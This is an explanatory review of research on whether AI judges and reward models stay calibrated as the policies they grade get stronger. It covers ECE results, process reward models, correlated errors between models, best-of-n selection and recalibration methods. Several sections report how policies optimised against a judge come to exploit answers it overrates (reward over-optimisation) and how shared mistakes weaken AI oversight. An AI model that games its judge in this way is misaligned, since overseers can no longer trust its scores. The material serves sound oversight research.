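Both judges had a higher ECE on the new policy's answers than on the answers used to fit the correction, where a low ECE is easier to achieve. The softmax judge's ECE more than doubled, while the decision model's rose by about half. The two were almost equally good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so the way a judge produces its probability can affect how well its calibration carries over to a new policy. The comparison isn't exact, because each judge trained its own copy of the policy and graded that copy's answers.

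The judge's error changed little during training. Throughout the run, its mean score stayed between 4 and 6 points below the policy's accuracy on the training problems. Meanwhile, the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a separate test of 500 competition problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and its answers became about a quarter longer. Length doesn't seem to have inflated the judge's scores, because a policy trained directly on the answer key wrote answers of almost the same length.

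Both judges' scores were too low on average, likely because of the base-rate effect. Only 36% of the answers used to fit the correction were correct, whereas the policy already solved 72% of MATH500 before training.

This kind of error does little harm in training. The algorithm subtracts the average score of the eight answers to a problem from each answer's score, so an error shared by all eight cancels out. That may be one reason the policy trained with the softmax judge still reached 75.5% on MATH500, which the researchers couldn't clearly distinguish from the decision model's 76.8%. The error would remain if a developer used the scores to decide which answers to publish.

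#### The same judge on harder problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor then trained the policy for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. They kept the same decision model and correction. The decision model's mean score was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct, and its ECE was 0.11.

The scores went from too low to too high, which is again consistent with the base-rate effect, since the base rate of 17% is well below the 36% used to fit the correction. If only the base rate had changed, a score of 0.5 should have been lowered to about 0.27. But the AUROC also fell, from 0.956 to 0.89, which suggests the answers had become harder to judge.

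Agnihotri and Kapoor describe the judge as overconfident on the hard problems. Its scores did overstate how likely the answers were to be correct, but it may not have been overconfident in its verdicts. If a score above 0.5 counts as an acceptance, the judge accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9–10% of the wrong ones. About 86% of its verdicts were therefore right, compared with 83% if it had rejected every answer.

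These figures also limit how confident the judge can have been in its verdicts. It accepted a share $a\approx0.19$ of all answers. If $m$ is the mean score of the accepted answers, its mean confidence was

$$2am+(1-a)-0.28\approx0.38m+0.53.$$

Since $m$ must lie between 0.5 and 1, mean confidence was between 0.72 and 0.91, so the confidence gap could have been anywhere from −0.14 to +0.05. About four-fifths of the verdicts were rejections, and scores that are too high make rejections look *less* certain than they should. The acceptances were less reliable, with only about 58% of them correct.

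The hard run shows that a judge's scores can go from too low to too high when evaluators move to harder problems. It doesn't show that calibration fails when a policy gets stronger, because the policy improved by only about two points on MATH500 and the biggest change was in the choice of problems.

#### How far the result extends

The judge's calibration held up in the main run even as its scores were used to train the policy, which is encouraging but weak evidence about much stronger policies. The policy's accuracy on MATH500 rose by less than five points, so even a judge whose mean score stayed the same would have become only slightly worse at estimating that accuracy. Each reward was also tested in only one training run.

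The judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that much of the benefit may have come from a strong judge teaching a weak policy. All the problems were in mathematics, and the researchers were testing their own company's judge. A test by another group, with a policy that starts weaker than the judge and ends up stronger, would be much more informative.

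### Scores for unfinished solutions

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, provide the widest comparison of policies. Researchers often read such a score as the probability that the policy will reach the correct answer. That probability depends on the policy as well as on the steps so far, because a strong model may solve the problem from a promising start where a weak one fails. The process reward model receives only the problem and the steps as input, with no information about which policy will write the rest.

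Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error into two parts. Let $r$ be the score for an unfinished solution. Let $q_1$ be the chance of success if the policy that produced the training labels continues the solution, and $q_2$ the chance if the current policy does. Then

$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).$$

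The term $r-q_1$ is the model's own error, which would remain even if the policy never changed. The term $q_1-q_2$ is the difference between the two policies' success rates. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.65 to a solution that the original policy would finish correctly 60% of the time. If a weaker policy succeeds 30% of the time, the score is 0.35 too high. If a stronger policy also succeeds 60% of the time, the score is still 0.05 too high. At 65% the error disappears, and at 80% the score is 0.15 too low.

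A stronger policy can therefore correct an overestimate even if the judge does not improve. Qiao and colleagues tested only the opposite case. They trained a process reward model for problems with images, then had a weaker model with 2 billion parameters finish the solutions. The reward model's scores were too high on average for both familiar and unfamiliar problems, and more so for the unfamiliar ones.

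#### Six policies

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared six policies with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each policy wrote eight solutions to every problem. The researchers cut each solution off after every step and had the same policy finish it eight times. They used the fraction of attempts that reached the right answer as the estimated chance of success, so two out of eight gave 0.25, and compared this estimate with the score.

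The table shows results for a Qwen process reward model with 7 billion parameters, with the policies ordered by their accuracy on MATH500. The AIME test used the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, which are much harder than most of MATH500. The last column weights every confidence bin equally, however many unfinished solutions it contains.

| Policy | MATH500 solved | MATH500 ECE | AIME solved | AIME ECE | AIME error, equal bins |
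|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.279 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.237 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.458 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.131 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.361 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.155 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.394 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.110 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.368 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 0.098 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.389 |

On MATH500, the ECE fell from 0.279 for the weakest policy to 0.098 for the strongest, as the formula suggests. The paper lists identical values for the ECE and the equal-bin error on MATH500, which may be a copying mistake. But the mean squared size of the overestimates also fell, from 0.223 to 0.085.

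Park and colleagues conclude that the scores overestimate weak policies most, but their ECE figures on AIME show the reverse. The error was more than twice as high for R1-Qwen-7B, which solved the most problems, as for Llama-3.2-1B, which solved almost none. The two R1 models usually write long solutions, so a length limit might have reduced their success. Even without them, the ECE was higher for the two Qwen policies than for the weaker Llama ones.

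The equal-bin error helps explain this. At any score, a solution by a weak policy was less likely to succeed than one by a stronger policy. For Llama-3.2-1B, success was close to zero at every score, so the error in each bin was about as large as the score. Averaged over bins from 0 to 1, that gives roughly 0.5, close to the 0.492 in the table. But most of that policy's unfinished solutions got low scores, which kept the ordinary ECE down. The stronger policies had many more solutions with high scores, and most of those failed too.

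The change in mean score can be estimated from the table. Overestimates made up at least 96% of the squared error on AIME for every policy, so the mean score was close to the success rate plus the ECE. That gives about 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B. Between these two models, the success rate rose by 14 percentage points and the mean score by about 41. These estimates are rough because the share of problems solved isn't exactly the average chance of success over all unfinished solutions.

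From MATH500 to AIME, Llama-3.2-1B's success rate fell by 22 points and its mean score by about 26, using the highest mean score that the MATH500 figures allow. R1-Qwen-7B's success rate fell by 61 points, but its mean score fell by only about 22. The process reward model apparently gave the weak policy suitably low scores on the harder problems, but scored the stronger policy's promising-looking solutions too high.

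Qiao and colleagues' formula doesn't rule this out, because it compares two policies continuing the *same* unfinished solution, whereas a stronger policy in practice also writes different steps. If those steps look better than they are, the model's own error, $r-q_1$, can grow by more than the difference between the policies shrinks. The AIME results suggest this happened, though they don't show which features of the solutions caused the error.

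#### Before the first step

The scores ignored the policy completely when there was no solution to look at. Park and colleagues used the score for a problem to decide how many solutions the policy should write, up to a maximum of 64. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

$$N=\frac{\log(0.01)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. With the original scores, the method requested an average of only about one solution per problem on both tests, for all six policies. A policy that solves a problem 14% of the time needs 31 attempts to reach 99%. One that solves it 0.4% of the time needs more than 1,000.

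Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) used the same six policies in *Distributional Process Reward Models* and warn that overconfident scores lead to too few attempts on hard problems. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the process reward model on policies' unfinished solutions to other problems, which reduced the ECE on AIME to below 0.1 for every policy. This is less impressive for the weakest policies, because a model that scored all their solutions near zero would also have a low ECE.

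These results apply only in part to judges of finished answers. A finished answer is either right or wrong, and no policy has to continue it. The chances $q_1$ and $q_2$ are therefore equal, so the second term of the formula is zero and a stronger policy can no longer correct an overestimate by completing the solution. Only the judge's own error is left, and the judge has to recognise a convincing wrong answer on its own.

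### The results side by side

In the table, "judge" is the share of right verdicts and "policy" is the share of correct answers. Asterisks mark confidence values estimated from accuracy and ECE.

| Study | Kind of shift | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence or score | Did the policy get stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference models, 2022 | Replies from better policies | Judge: 74% to 67% | Unknown | Yes |
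| LeVine and colleagues | Translated source texts | Judge: 72.3% to 70.3% | Down about 6 points* | No |
| LeVine and colleagues | Translated summaries | Judge: 72.3% to 65.7% | Down about 1 point* | No |
| LeVine and colleagues | A few random word changes | Judge: down | Down by less | No |
| LeVine and colleagues | Many random word changes | Judge: down further | Catches up with accuracy | No |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | 100 steps of training | Policy: 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH500 | Mean score stays 4–6 points below accuracy on the training problems | Yes, slightly |
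| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Training on hard problems only | Policy: only 17% correct | Goes from too low to 11 points too high | Slightly, but the problems changed more |
| Qiao and colleagues | A weaker policy finishes the solutions | Unknown | Scores too high on average | No, weaker |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 | Policy: 23% to 80% | ECE falls from 0.28 to 0.10 | Yes |
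| Park and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B to R1-Qwen-7B on AIME | Policy: 0.4% to 14% | Mean score rises from about 0.24 to 0.65* | Yes |

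## Why might confidence stay high?

A judge's confidence can stay high while its accuracy falls if the same thing that causes it to miss errors also keeps its confidence high. The judge could be relying on how well an answer is written, or making the same mistakes as the policy. A developer could also have used the judge's scores to choose or train the policy, which favours answers that the judge overrates. Researchers have linked all three causes to wrong verdicts, but few also measured confidence, so most of what follows about confidence is inference.

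### Well-written mistakes

Zhou and colleagues' count of surface-level errors suggests that a stronger policy tends to write clear, consistent solutions even when they are wrong. A judge that treats clarity as a sign of correctness will accept more of these wrong solutions. If its confidence also depends on clarity, it will be as confident in them as in correct ones.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether judges favour the wrong answers of stronger models. Eight open models solved problems from three mathematics datasets, ranging from grade-school exercises to competition problems, and then served as judges. Each judge saw two solutions to the same problem, in both orders, and decided whether both, neither or only one was correct.

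When exactly one of the two solutions to a problem was correct, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which model had produced it. Accuracy was closely related to the difference in the two models' success rates ($r^2$ above 0.78). Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy as a judge sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model was right, but judges' accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker model was right.

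The judges favoured stronger models' wrong answers. The 20% figure is less striking than it sounds, though, because guessing among four verdicts would give 25%, and a judge that called both solutions correct also counted as wrong. Such a judge still failed to reject the stronger model's mistake.

The judge may stay confident because it would make the same mistake as the strong model, rather than because the strong model writes well. Problems that a weak model solves and a strong one fails are unusual, and the strong model's mistake on them may be one that most capable models make.

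Stephan and colleagues studied the role of style by predicting the judges' verdicts from the wording of the solutions. Simple classifiers predicted 69% to 73% of the verdicts correctly using only sequences of parts of speech, and 71% to 76% using the words themselves. These results don't establish the paper's conclusion that judges decide largely independently of the reasoning. Wording can be related to correctness, so the verdicts of a judge that checked every step perfectly would also be partly predictable from it. Also, if a judge gives one of the four verdicts most of the time, a classifier can do well by always guessing that verdict.

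The experiment recorded the judges' verdicts but not their confidence. The best evidence that writing affects confidence is Li and colleagues' style test, in which JEV's most confident verdicts were wrong more often when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. In a related result from *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated single responses to 5,000 prompts, and the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. The paper's explanation is that most responses look strong when a judge sees them alone. A judge that rates nearly everything highly is unlikely to mark a response down for a subtle mistake, although a rating is not a direct measure of confidence.

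Better judges may be less susceptible, since elaborate wrong answers barely reduced GPT-6's accuracy in Li and colleagues' test.

### Shared mistakes

A judge without a reference answer often solves the problem itself and compares answers. If it makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, the answers match and the wrong answer appears to be confirmed.

How much a match is worth depends on how often wrong answers coincide. Suppose that the judge and the policy each solve half of the questions, and that the judge accepts an answer whenever it matches its own. The two models are then both right exactly as often as they are both wrong, however much the questions they solve overlap. If their answers coincide with probability $g$ when both are wrong, the share of accepted answers that are right is

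$$\frac{1}{1+g}.$$

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark. Pairs agreed 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options.

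With $g=0.13$, about 89% of the accepted answers in the example are right, but with $g=0.42$ only 70% are. A judge that set its confidence as if wrong answers matched only by chance would therefore be overconfident by about 18 points. This is an illustration, since Kim, Garg and colleagues didn't measure confidence. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer key, because two models that both give the true answer would seem to share a mistake wherever the key is wrong.

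#### Do stronger models share more mistakes?

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after controlling for whether they came from the same company. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A regression predicts that this would rise to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that also uses the models' probabilities:

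$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models choose the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is that chance for two unrelated models that give the correct options the same average probabilities as these two do. A value of 0 means that the models are no more alike than their performance implies. The value is especially high when both models put most of their probability on the same wrong options, so it reflects shared confidence as well as shared answers.

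The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

This comparison paired models of roughly equal ability, but a fixed judge falls behind an improving policy. The regression by Kim, Garg and colleagues fits that case better. With a judge of average accuracy, the predicted agreement on wrong answers rises by about 5 points on HELM and 1 point on the Hugging Face set when the policy improves by one standard deviation. Shared mistakes may therefore become more common when only the policy improves, but they increase much more when a developer upgrades both models.

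#### What shared mistakes do to verdicts

Goel and colleagues also tested whether judges are more lenient with models like themselves. Nine judges graded 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing reference answers. Judges accepted more answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for the models' accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was lowest for the four judges with at least 32 billion parameters.

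In one case, Qwen2.5-72B as judge accepted 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't prove similarity causes the leniency. Proving it would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

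A different result seems to suggest the opposite. Kim, Garg and colleagues used a judge model's answers as the answer key for other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge but understated that of stronger ones, because a judge that only compares answers marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. A judge grading a stronger policy should then err mostly by rejecting correct answers.

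Zhou and colleagues' judges, however, accepted nearly all of the strongest policies' correct answers. They also saw the policy's reasoning, which may have persuaded them to abandon their own answer. Shared mistakes alone therefore can't explain how judges treat strong policies.

#### Questions that the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a judge's own mistakes affect its verdicts. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions with corrected references. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then served as judges.

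The table shows how well the judges agreed with the experts when they chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. "Own" means the judge received its own answer as the reference, and "human" means it received the expert's.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own | Human | Couldn't answer: no reference | Own | Human |
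|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge agreed less with the experts on questions that it had answered incorrectly. These questions were probably harder, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the lower agreement, because giving the judges a correct answer written by a human restored most of it.

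Using a judge's own answer as the reference helped when the answer was correct and gave no consistent help when it was wrong. A wrong answer also seems to have lowered agreement, but this is less clear. On the questions that the judges couldn't answer, agreement fell for four judges and stayed the same for the fifth, but the margins of error overlap. When the judges graded single answers, agreement rose for two of them and fell for three.

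A judge that has just written a wrong solution has no obvious reason to doubt an answer that matches it, so its confidence may stay high. Krumdick and colleagues didn't measure confidence, and this explanation is still untested.

#### Confident mistakes that judges share

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the closest link between shared mistakes and confidence. It compares two decision models, JEV and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five checked texts against rubric criteria, across 5,003 text-criterion pairs.

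When JEV was wrong with high confidence, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if their mistakes were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Other models therefore often share a judge's most confident mistakes. If policies share them too, they will write wrong answers that the judge confidently accepts.

That last step is an inference, because the study compared judges with one another and not with a policy. The study also counted a verdict as a mistake if it differed from the human label. Most judges gave lower ratings than people did on most of the datasets with graded scales, so some of the shared "mistakes" may reflect a stricter reading of the rubric. Despite the shared mistakes, JEV's confidence still helped to identify its errors on six of the seven datasets of this kind.

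### Selection for answers that the judge overrates

Developers often use a judge to choose the best of several answers, a method called best-of-$n$ sampling. The chosen answer is likely to be better than average, but the judge is also likely to have overrated it.

Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, $s=q+e$, where $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 16 answers scores on average $1.77\times1.41\approx2.5$.

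To find out how much of that is error, note that

$$\mathbb{E}[e\mid s]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}\,s=\frac{s}{2}.$$

Half of the score, about 1.25, is real quality and half is error. An average answer isn't overrated. With 64 answers, the best score rises to about 3.3, of which 1.7 is error. The system that returns the chosen answer is therefore a stronger policy than the model alone, and the judge overrates it more.

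This doesn't have to ruin the judge's calibration. In this simple model, a developer who halves every score gets the right average quality for any number of samples. But the correction can fail if questions differ in difficulty.

Suppose a policy always answers half of the questions correctly and always answers the other half wrongly. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, always with a confidence of 0.9. With one answer per question, 90% of the accepted answers are correct, so the judge's acceptances are calibrated. Now suppose the policy writes 16 answers to each question, and we keep one that the judge accepts, if any. For a question the policy always gets wrong, the chance that the judge accepts at least one answer is $1-0.9^{16}\approx81\%$. For a question it always gets right, the chance is almost 100%. Only $1/(1+0.81)\approx55\%$ of the kept answers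 are therefore correct, but the judge's confidence in them is still 0.9.

The example assumes that the judge's errors on different answers to the same question are independent. If the judge accepted either all or none of the answers to a question, selection would make no difference.

#### Over-optimisation

Training a policy against a judge is a stronger form of selection. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human graders and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimised policies against the smaller models, with either best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

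The researchers also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gap between the two reward models' scores grew by a similar amount for both policies. The overrating therefore depended on how hard the researchers optimised the policy, and very little on its size.

A natural remedy is to use several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested such ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* and found that they worked better than single reward models, especially if the members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But ensembles didn't eliminate the problem, because all the members sometimes overrated the same features, such as list formatting. When that happens, their agreement makes an inflated score look reliable.

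Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar limit with recent judges. Sending JEV's doubtful verdicts to one of the inexpensive language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they used the labels to choose the threshold for doubt.

Training doesn't always inflate a judge's scores. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main training run, the judge's mean score stayed below the policy's accuracy throughout. Selection also matters less if the policy trained on an answer key or against a different judge that doesn't share the first judge's errors.

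### Why confidence might fall instead

Agreement over repeated runs can show that a problem is too hard for a judge only if the judge fails in different ways. Suppose four of its ten runs arrive at the policy's wrong answer and accept it, while the other six reach other answers and reject it. The majority verdict correctly rejects the policy's answer, with a confidence of only 0.6. But if the judge makes the policy's mistake in nine of the ten runs, it accepts the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9.

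The 12 judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* gave inconsistent ratings when they rated the same response ten times, but this doesn't show that they varied most on problems they couldn't solve. In Tian and colleagues' tests, however, Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have repeated nearly all its verdicts across runs, including the wrong ones.

Repeated runs can also remove part of the score inflation caused by selection. Suppose half the error variance in the best-of-16 example is random variation between runs, and the other half is a bias that every run shares. If the judge scores the chosen answer again, the random part averages out and the expected score falls from 2.5 to about 1.9. This is still above the true quality of 1.25 because the shared bias remains.

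The table lists what could lower each measure of confidence and what could keep it high. These are predictions based on how the measures work, not experimental results.

| Measure | What could lower it when the judge can't solve the problem | What could keep it high |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over repeated runs | Runs that reach different solutions | A mistake that every run repeats, or an answer that persuades every run |
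| Token probability without prior reasoning | Similar probabilities for both verdicts | Good writing that makes acceptance more likely |
| Token probability after reasoning | Very little, because the verdict copies the conclusion | Reasoning that ends in a firm but wrong conclusion |
| Stated confidence | Doubts that the judge notices and reports | A habit of stating similar numbers for every verdict |
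| Probe on hidden states | Internal signs of doubt | Answers unlike those used to fit the probe |
| Difference between two rewards | Two answers with similar rewards | Selection for features that the reward model overrates |

The last measure can fall just because a new policy's answers resemble each other. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the same reward model can clearly separate one policy's answers and barely separate another's. They measure the separation by the variance of the rewards, which is half the mean squared difference between the rewards of two random answers. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a typical difference is about 1.4, which gives a confidence of 0.80 under the Bradley–Terry model. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the typical difference is 0.28 and the confidence is 0.57.

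Such a fall in confidence is weak evidence about accuracy. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly while giving them almost equal rewards. A stronger policy could therefore make a reward model *underconfident* if the policy's answers received similar rewards but the model still ranked them accurately.

The judge's training may also keep its confidence high, with little variation. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers only. On AIME 2024 competition problems, the model's mean confidence in its own answers rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A version of the ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

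Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that this kind of reward pushes a model to put all its probability on a single solution. The reward alone doesn't force that outcome, because spreading the probability over several correct solutions would earn the same reward. The experiment also tested a model's answers, not its verdicts as a judge. If judges trained this way behave similarly, their verdicts will agree more often across repeated runs, whether or not those verdicts are right.

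A developer could learn which cause applies by having the judge solve each problem several times before it sees the policy's answer. If the judge's solutions differ widely, the developer can take that as a warning. If most of them contain the policy's mistake, the two models share it, and more runs won't help. If the judge usually finds the correct answer but still accepts the policy's wrong one, the policy's solution has probably persuaded it. This may have happened to Qwen2.5-72B on Zhou and colleagues' problem about prime numbers.

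## Can calibration be restored for a stronger policy?

A developer can often restore a judge's calibration with labelled answers from the stronger policy, and sometimes even a small number of labels helps. Corrections fitted on a weaker policy's answers are riskier, because they carry over that policy's base rate and its kind of mistakes. Methods that need no new labels assume that something about the judge or the answers stays the same, and a stronger policy can break those assumptions. Singh and colleagues propose retraining the judge on strong answers, which also requires labels.

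### Recalibration with two parameters

Platt scaling is a common way to correct a judge's probabilities. It turns a raw score $s$ into log-odds, multiplies them by a slope $a$, adds a constant $b$ and turns the result back into a probability:

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\ell+b)}},\qquad \ell=\log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

The developer takes some labelled answers and chooses the $a$ and $b$ that make those labels most probable. A slope $a$ below 1 makes extreme scores less extreme, and the constant $b$ moves every score up or down. Temperature scaling is a simpler version with $b=0$, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

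Suppose the fit on a weak policy's answers gives $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.7$. The map then lowers a raw score of 0.95 to 0.68. If a new policy raises the base rate from 0.40 to 0.80 and nothing else changes, $b$ should rise by $\log 6\approx1.8$, and the same raw score should become 0.93. The old map would make the judge badly underconfident about answers with that score.

A developer who knows the new base rate can correct the constant. Subtler errors are harder to adjust for, because they make a high score weaker evidence that an answer is right. The slope then usually has to fall too, and the developer can't tell by how much from the base rate alone.

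### An audit of 1,176 transfers

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tested how well such maps carry over from one kind of task to another. Its eight tasks included school mathematics, short programs, summaries and yes-or-no questions, with 40 items each. The judge saw a reference answer and stated how likely the policy's answer was to be correct.

In each transfer, the researchers fitted a map on 24 answers from one task and applied it to 24 answers from another. They counted a map as harmful if it gave a worse Brier score than the judge's original scores. The table covers the main 448 transfers, with eight judges of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The mean Brier scores are calculated from the average changes in the paper.

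| Correction | Labels from the new task | Mean Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling, fitted on one other task | 0 | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on one other task | 0 | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on all seven other tasks | 0 | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the new task | 16 | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on the new task | 16 | 0.243 | 9% |

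Transferred Platt maps helped on average but did harm in a third of cases. In about a fifth of the fits, the slope was nearly zero, so the map gave every answer almost the same probability and did little except apply one task's base rate to another. The paper attributes the near-zero slopes to tasks on which the policy was nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

Temperature scaling with 16 new labels did best, but its Brier score of 0.243 is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by giving every answer a probability of 0.5. These small judges were so overconfident, and so poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, that most of the improvement could have come from pulling their scores toward 0.5.

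Better judges gained less from new labels and were at greater risk from Platt maps fitted on other tasks. Four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters had a raw Brier score of 0.299. Maps from other tasks made it worse in 55% of transfers, while maps fitted on 16 labels from the new task lowered it to about 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw score of 0.232. Maps from other tasks raised it to 0.284 on average, while maps fitted on 16 new labels lowered it to 0.18 and did not make it worse in any transfer. Sonnet was the only frontier judge in the audit, so its result is suggestive at most.

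The policy stayed the same within each transfer, and both policies were small (1 and 1.5 billion parameters). The audit therefore shows that maps often fail when the *task* changes. A stronger policy on the same questions could cause a smaller or larger shift.

#### Equal base rates don't make a map safe

Before reusing a map, a team might compare the old and new policies' shares of correct answers. The audit calls the difference between these shares the accuracy gap, and it includes a simple proof that a gap of zero does not guarantee that the old map is safe to reuse.

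Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a score of 0.25 and the other half a score of 0.75. In the old setting, 25% of the low-scoring answers and 75% of the high-scoring ones are correct, so the judge is calibrated. In the new setting, those two percentages are swapped. Half of all answers are still correct and the scores have the same distribution, but each score is now 50 percentage points away from the share of answers with that score that are correct.

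A complete reversal is unlikely in practice, but harder questions can produce a milder version. In the earlier illustration, the weak policy got 40% of its answers right, and so did the strong policy on harder questions. Yet 65% of the weak policy's accepted answers were correct, compared with 44% of the strong policy's.

The measured accuracy gap was also a poor predictor of the harm from a transferred Platt map. Its correlation with the resulting change in Brier score was 0.25 (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.55), and only 0.09 for the second policy. The judge's Brier score on 16 labelled answers from the new task was a better predictor of how the corrected scores would perform there.

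The researchers also used the gap to build a formal test that rejects a map only when its calibration error must exceed a limit. The test made no false rejections in simulations, but with 1,024 labels it rejected only 13% of the maps whose error exceeded the limit. A team with that many labels would do better to fit a new map.

### Correcting a pass rate

Sometimes a team doesn't need a probability for each answer and only wants to know how often the policy is right. The judge's acceptance rate is a biased estimate of this, but a standard formula from medical testing can correct it. Let $A$ be the share of answers that the judge accepts. With base rate $p$, true positive rate $t$ and true negative rate $n$,

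$$A=pt+(1-p)(1-n).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend:

$$p=\frac{A+n-1}{t+n-1}.$$

The team estimates $t$ and $n$ from answers that people have labelled. The correction divides by Youden's $J$, which approaches zero as the judge approaches guessing, so the correction breaks down.

The formula's main advantage is that it allows the base rate to change. Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this in a comparison where they deliberately shifted the base rates. The pass-rate correction was off by less than 0.007 on average, far less than their own map. But the correction doesn't help if the policy's answers change $t$ and $n$.

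The illustration from earlier shows what can go wrong. On the weak policy's answers, the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a true negative rate of 0.68. On the strong policy's answers, the rates are 0.98 and 0.17, and the judge accepts 95% of the answers to the same questions. A team that reuses the old rates gets

$$\frac{0.95+0.68-1}{0.90+0.68-1}=\frac{0.63}{0.58}\approx109\%,$$

although the strong policy is right only 80% of the time.

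| Answers graded | Acceptance rate | Rates used | Corrected pass rate | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 55% | Weak policy's | 40% | 40% |
| Strong policy, same questions | 95% | Weak policy's | 109% | 80% |
| Strong policy, harder questions | 89% | Weak policy's | 98% | 40% |
| Strong policy, same questions | 95% | Strong policy's | 80% | 80% |

An attentive team would notice a result of 109%, because it is impossible. But software may hide the problem, because Lee and colleagues' formula for the confidence interval replaces values above 100% with 100%. The 98% result on harder questions is worse, because it is a possible pass rate but is wrong by 58 points.

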